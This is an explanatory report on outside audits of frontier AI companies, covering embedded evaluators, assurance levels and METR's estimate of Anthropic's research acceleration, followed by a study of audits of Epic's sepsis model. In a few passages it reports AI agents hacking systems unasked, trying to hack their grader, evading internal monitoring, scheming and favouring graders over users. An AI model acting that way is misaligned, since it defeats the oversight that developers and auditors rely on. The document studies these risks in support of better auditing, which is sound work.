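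Access may be the hardest part to get right. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump told reporters on the day of the signing that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. The most useful evidence may be outside the models. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models was involved in a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Testing the finished model would not reveal such warnings. An auditor might find them by interviewing staff and reading their messages, but the accord doesn't promise access to either.

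Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump calls "morally binding". He said at the signing that he was considering a board of about ten people to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the agreement as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

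The words "auditor or evaluator" allow a company to choose a university team or a non-profit for the external assessment. Other outsiders have no part in the process. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the published commitments don't require the company to show anyone else the result, even though the accord says these checks will give the public confidence. From January, journalists and researchers can ask each company whom it hired, what else that firm sells it, and what the audit leaves out. If a company declines to answer, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its audit was thorough.

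## Outside assessment of frontier AI companies

The companies that signed the White House accord build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Outside evaluators have mostly tested the finished models shortly before release. But many of the controls the accord covers apply months earlier, and much of the risk arises in parts of the company that these tests can't cover.

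### Risks that a test of the product misses

In the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

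Companies also use new models internally, often long before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, warns that a model with harmful aims could start running inside the company without authorisation, or corrupt the training of its successor. The chance of anyone noticing depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents shows why those procedures need checking. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained through rewards for what it does. Nobody could have found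 this gap by questioning ChatGPT. The company now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier companies to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Testing a model's answers can provide evidence about misuse and behaviour, but it can't show whether an employee could copy the model's weights or how the company makes decisions, including whether it would release a model despite a worrying result from a good safety test.

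Frontier models can also react to signs that someone is testing them, which makes records of their ordinary use inside the company more valuable.

### The organisations doing this work

METR has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure model use. Much of its public work consists of reviewing companies' own arguments that their models are safe. In March, for example, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted version. An appendix describes how METR carried out the review.

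In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and broadly worded questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

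Apollo Research has worked more as a research partner. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint studies with OpenAI, including a test of training methods meant to prevent scheming. One of the studies found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. Transluce needed only API access for its study of how models respond to different users.

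University groups also mostly rely on public products and whatever legal protection the developer offers. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any university among the evaluators for their new programmes of deeper access. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can therefore considerably influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published.

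### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between assessments that reach the same favourable conclusion from different evidence. For example, one auditor may have read the company's internal records, while another read only the company's summary of them.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
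|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information the company provides about a particular system | Much of what the company says | Whether that system has certain properties | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including about the company as a whole | Fewer of the company's statements | How well the company manages its main risks, if it has not seriously deceived the auditor | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
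| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions still | More about the whole company, but without excluding serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with evidence strong enough to expose deception | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors all internal use of its newest model. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitoring software on examples the company supplies. This test could show how often the software catches bad behaviour, but not how much of the model's work it covers. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the monitoring logs with the company's computing records. If the model ran for 100,000 chip-hours and the logs cover 80,000, a fifth of its work went unmonitored. At the two highest levels, the auditor would also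 need ways to check that the company had not altered the records or left a data centre out of them.

Nobody can yet reliably audit a developer that tries to game the process. METR acknowledged after a pilot review in 2025 that its practices would not withstand such an attempt. Brundage and colleagues recommend AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the baseline for frontier AI, AAL-2 as the next step for the leading companies, and research and pilots to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible. They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for instance after the company changes the model.

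Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the levels. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, raises a stronger objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about safety that someone could prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A company may also have unintentionally trained its models to do well on the tests it uses.

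Her objection applies even to AAL-4. An auditor might establish that a company had been completely honest about its tests, but the tests might still be poor measures of danger. The levels grade how far an auditor has checked the company's account, so a reader also needs to know whether the company's testing methods work.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, developers have less time to find and fix problems in each model before the next one arrives. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR tried to measure the acceleration at Anthropic and estimate how much of it came from AI.

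METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included data on the computing power used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores of internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

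METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to most of the METR staff involved, so apparently not all of them shared it.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The speed-up is a ratio of two rates:

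speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before then

METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A speed-up of 1.9 means, for example, that a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

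Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Someone with access to only the public models could still have argued that progress had continued at the same rate apart from one jump.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the rate by only about 20%. The 80% estimate is the least certain of the main figures, because Anthropic was changing other things at the same time and nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI.

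News coverage omitted some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, on which progress is easiest to measure, and its comparison period began in March 2024.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's private and public accounts of the acceleration. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately it was less definite. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

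METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true if the actual figure was 1.97, but most readers would not guess from "not yet" that the company was within a few hundredths of two and thought it might already have passed it.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated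 progress. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's review influenced the announcement, but the company may already have been planning it.

### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

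| Claim | Basis available to the public | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic said in August that the speed-up was below two | The August report | Yes |
| Anthropic's released models have improved | Public benchmark results | Yes, though they show the acceleration less clearly |
| The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | METR's published estimate | Partly; the scores of unreleased models have to be taken on trust |
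| Private figures in August implied a speed-up of 1.97 | METR's account of the private report | No |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgement | No |
| No observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration | METR's conclusion; Anthropic redacted the analysis | No |

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could learn from its training methods. The redactions might also be good for safety if they keep other companies from speeding up. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. A second group of experts might therefore have interpreted it differently, and the public can't find out whether they would have.

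One remedy would be to show the full evidence to someone else who can keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive unredacted audit reports while the public gets a summary. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material.

### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He argued that this would let outsiders verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies.

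The evaluators would have a right to publish their findings, according to Krywko. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, who had both warned that auditors working alongside a company's staff would lose their independence, also objected to the redactions. Chiodo said that a company which reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The rule against hiding unfavourable findings doesn't fully address these objections, because a company could leave a finding in place but remove the evidence for it, claiming that the evidence is proprietary. The company could then dismiss the finding as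 unsupported.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence because it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

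METR's November assessment is an early test of these objections. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff publicly criticised the company's August report, which counts against the fear of capture, although ties may strengthen over years. The fear about redactions looks better founded, because they kept most of the best evidence from the public. However, the assessment began a month before Amodei's essay, so its terms may differ from those he proposed.

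### What companies have done since September

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and that Anthropic can still require redaction of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says the company is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that own shares in the company they assess.

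OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November the company announced pilots with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
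- Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access in the pilots as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilots are narrower than what Altman promised. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities, but only within one training run.

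He also thinks that Goodfire's part resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to a company improving its own product than to a third-party audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by contrast, promises independent findings for the public as well as the company.

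Apollo Research's terms for publication are unusually detailed. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but also gives it a good deal of control over what Chiodo considers an auditor's most important source.

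Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. None of the announced programmes gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed including embedded evaluators in frontier AI legislation. A legal requirement would at least address Gyges's complaint that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

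### The case for relying on internal teams

Developers have a good argument that their own staff are the best people to assess their models. Staff know which test results apply to which version, which alarms are usually false, and what the company tried and abandoned. They can also fix a problem the day they find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, therefore treats outside assessment as a supplement to developers' internal work. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators understand a company's systems less well than the company does, and lists closing that gap as an aim of its programme.

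Some critics of the companies supply evidence for this view. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that it can't audit any role it lacks. By that standard, six people can examine only a small part of a frontier company. Confidentiality is another difficulty, because some details of safety work could help criminals or competitors, and each additional person who knows them could leak them.

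However, an internal team's knowledge is useful to the public only if the company reports it candidly. Anthropic's staff had reached nearly the same estimate as METR months earlier, but the company's public report gave a more reassuring impression. Internal teams can also make methodological mistakes despite knowing the system well, as METR found when it examined the survey behind the February report.

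The outsiders also learned from their access. Well-informed people relying on public information had estimated a much smaller speed-up than the one in Anthropic's private report. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

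## How the three kinds of audit work together

Companies, customers and outsiders can each find flaws that the others miss. But a second kind of audit helps much less if it covers the same things as the first. Tests of a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show both the benefit and the problem.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed procedure for a first-party audit, which has five stages. The paper applies it to two imaginary products: a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth, and a tool that screens families for child abuse.

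| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Photo booth example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it might affect and which company principles apply | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment | The worst likely outcome is annoyed or excluded customers |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview staff and list ways the product could fail | Map of staff and system, interview notes, failure analysis | The booth may ignore people with autism, or people whose culture favours a serious face in photographs |
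| Artifact collection | Gather the records that should exist and note the gaps | Checklist, descriptions of the data and model | About 78% of the training faces belong to people aged 45 or under |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart | The detector works less well for some under-represented groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Repair plan, design history file, final report | Retrain on more varied faces, and leave the smile trigger off unless customers choose it |

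The mapping stage comes before testing because it produces the list of possible failures that determines what the auditors test. Early access also lets the company repair the booth before selling it.

Raji and colleagues borrowed the design history file from medical devices, whose makers must document each stage of development. If a team accepts more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, the file should show who made that value judgment and why. Without a file, an auditor who arrives two years later may find that everyone involved in the decision has left.

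The child-abuse tool shows why it helps to audit before release. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead. Raji and colleagues conclude that the company might delay or cancel the project. But their auditors only advise the managers, who make the decision. A company could give the audit more force by requiring the lead auditor's signature before any release.

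The procedure also measures a product against the company's own principles, and it does not specify how similar the error rates for different groups have to be. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, and the paper acknowledges that internal auditors share their employer's interests.

### What a customer can test

A vendor can test its product at a few sites, but each new customer has different people, records and working habits. The customer also knows what happened to its own patients or applicants. It can best use this knowledge by running a silent test, in which the software runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. The customer can then fairly compare the output with what happened later, because the output can't influence anyone's decisions.

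*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent test at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. The hospitals were considering the second version of a model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier. They trained it on about 250,000 of their own patient visits, then ran it silently on 198,494 later ones.

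The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. At one possible alert setting, the model caught 82% of cases under the definition it was trained on, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find each case. The hospitals could decide whether that was worthwhile before nurses received any alerts.

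An outsider could not have run this test, and Epic gives full details of the model's development only to customers. Customers have the most leverage before they sign. They can ask for a period of silent testing, notice of each new version, access to the logs and the right to end the contract if the product fails an agreed standard. They should also ask for the right to publish, because publishing a bad result can help protect patients at other hospitals.

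### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

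One of them was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 27,697 of its patients over 38,455 hospital stays. This was partly a second-party audit, since a customer supplied the data, and partly a third-party one, since academics chose the question and published the answer. The AUC was 0.63. The published counts also give the following table for the alert threshold they studied:

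| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, compared with about 5% of those without one. Doctors had also started treating most of the 843 detected cases in good time. The other 183 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert might have helped one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

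The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two sets of figures differed. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that wasn't clinically meaningful. The US health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need had a similar problem.

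Epic objected that the researchers had not done the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals need to do before deploying the model, according to Tech Brew's *Study* (2021). It also told the Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had overlooked two published studies of the model (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*). The objection about tuning is reasonable, but it applies equally to any hospital that used the model without tuning it.

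Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also suggested a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses. This would reduce false alarms but raise the share of cases the model misses above 67%. It would not change the AUC, which accounts for every possible threshold.

### What publication added

Before 2021, a hospital considering Epic's sepsis model had Epic's information sheet and any tests it had run itself. The Michigan paper criticised the industry's "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", as quoted by HealthDay (2021). Its publication gave every hospital figures from a user that did not sell a sepsis model, and Epic had to respond publicly.

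Other researchers could also build on the result. A later study compared more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, a pattern that a single customer could not have found in its own records.

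In 2024, another Michigan team tested whether the model was predicting sepsis or repeating what doctors already suspected. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the model can use that order because it is in the patient's record, but a warning that comes after the order is of little use. For about 77,000 adults, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the result to a coin toss.

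### The model since 2022

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before use, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. This definition, Sepsis-3, was published in 2016, two years before Epic released the first version of the model, though Epic's spokesperson said it did not exist when the company developed that version (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The published criticism probably contributed to the overhaul, since Epic addressed several faults that researchers had identified.

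*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of the new version. The researchers compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained the new version on its own data. For the alert figures, they set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

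| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Epic's own tests of the second version had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were close to the independent ones. But they did not show how much hospitals differ. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss many patients.

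The new version also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that gap, and the researchers excluded them. A setting that caught 60% of the remaining cases would therefore give advance warning of only about 42% of all cases. The study did not test whether the alerts save lives.

As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, some hospitals had turned off the original alerts, and doctors at others ignored them. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a competing product from Bayesian Health.

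### How much another audit adds

Suppose a product has 100 serious flaws. Insiders miss 30 of them, and outsiders, who have less access, miss 50. The number that both miss depends on how many of the insiders' 30 the outsiders also miss:

flaws missed by both = flaws missed by insiders × share of those that outsiders also miss

| Relation between the two audits | Share of insiders' missed flaws that outsiders also miss | Flaws missed by both |
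|---|---|---|
| Outsiders look mainly where insiders did not | 20% | 6 |
| The misses are independent | 50% | 15 |
| The audits are similar | 80% | 24 |
| Outsiders miss everything that insiders miss | 100% | 30 |

In the last row, the outside auditors find 50 flaws, but the insiders already knew about all of them, so the audit adds nothing. A second internal team that missed only 30 flaws would miss fewer than the outsiders. But if it shared the first team's data and assumptions and missed 27 of the same 30 flaws, it would find only three that the first team missed, making it much less useful than weaker auditors whose misses were independent. When the insiders' and outsiders' misses are independent, 15 flaws remain, and a customer who missed 60% of flaws, independently of both groups, would reduce that to nine.

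Auditors are less likely to miss the same problems if they use different data, ask different questions and answer to different people. If a second team at Epic had tested the first version of the company's sepsis model with the same billing codes and definition of onset, it would probably have confirmed the AUC of about 0.8. The Michigan researchers, who had no reason to protect sales, got a different answer because they changed the definition and used their own hospital's patients.

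A new question can reveal a problem in data that someone has already analysed. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. When they used each patient's highest score, which is the usual method, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they tested whether the scores at regular intervals predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 on a similar question, but unlike Tuttle and colleagues they had trained the model locally, and their method of calculation also differed.

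Repeating a test is still worthwhile if a decision depends on one result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication can reveal coding errors and biased scoring. It distinguishes replication from assessments in which outsiders use their own methods and are more likely to find risks the developer never considered.

Comparing two teams' lists can also help estimate how many flaws remain. If insiders found 70 flaws and outsiders found 50, with 35 on both lists, the estimated total is 70 × 50 / 35 = 100, of which 15 are on neither list. This assumes that a flaw missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. If the outsiders had found only flaws already on the insiders' list, the estimate would be 70 × 50 / 50 = 70, and the teams would conclude that they had found everything even if the true total were 100. Agreement between similar audits is therefore weak evidence that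 a product is safe.

### Which audit is likely to find which flaw

| Flaw | Best placed to find it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable training data or a risky design choice | First-party | Staff can see the data and change the design before release |
| A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave | First-party, or third-party with white-box access | Ordinary inputs may never set it off |
| Poor accuracy at one site | Second-party | The customer has local records and outcomes |
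| Too many alerts for staff to handle | Second-party | The customer knows how its staff work |
| An update that makes a working product worse | Second-party | The customer can compare results before and after |
| Higher error rates for a group that the vendor never measured, as in facial analysis | Third-party | Outsiders can choose the groups and build a new test set |
| Errors that hurt people who are not the customer, as with COMPAS | Third-party | Neither vendor nor customer may ask about them |
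| A pattern visible only across many customers | Third-party with pooled data | One customer sees only its own cases |
| A misleading public claim | Third-party | Outsiders are free to contradict the company |

The table shows which auditor has the best chance of finding a problem, but that auditor may not look for it. Michigan Medicine could measure the sepsis model's local accuracy because it had researchers with the time and skill to do so. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them first.

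### What three audits cost

Some duplication is useful because the sepsis model's results varied so much between hospitals. Hospitals waste more effort when each designs its own test, with its own definition of sepsis, because nobody can then compare the figures. Wong and colleagues avoided this by running the same analysis at all four health systems and combining the results without sharing patient data. Smaller hospitals could use the same method with fewer specialists.

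Organisations outside medicine could use a standard procedure too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers interview questions and a scoring guide for assessors. The researchers tried them on a public agency's tool for allocating housing and a private company's tool for tagging documents. The early results were encouraging, although the researchers were testing their own method. They also count anyone outside the team that built or runs the system as a third party, which could include someone who works for the same organisation.

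The risk of leaking secrets depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. The Michigan researchers needed the model's scores and their patients' records, but not Epic's formula. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger needs much more sensitive access. A sensible compromise is to let a few outsiders see confidential design records under strict security, while others test the product's results.

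Having three audits can also make people feel safer than they are. Epic expected hospitals to validate and tune its model, while many hospitals relied on Epic's figures, so what appeared to be two audits could really be one. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". A contract can reduce this risk by specifying who will test what and which results would stop the hospital from using the product.

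Finally, outsiders may end up doing the company's testing for it. Hospital staff and academics did much of the published work on Epic's model, and Epic could use their findings to improve a product it sells. That also benefits the public, but a company that expects free help may cut back on its own tests. In the earlier example, independent outsiders reduced the undetected flaws from 30 to 15. If the company tested less and missed 60 flaws instead of 30, the two groups together would miss 30 again, and the outsiders' work would only have saved the company money.
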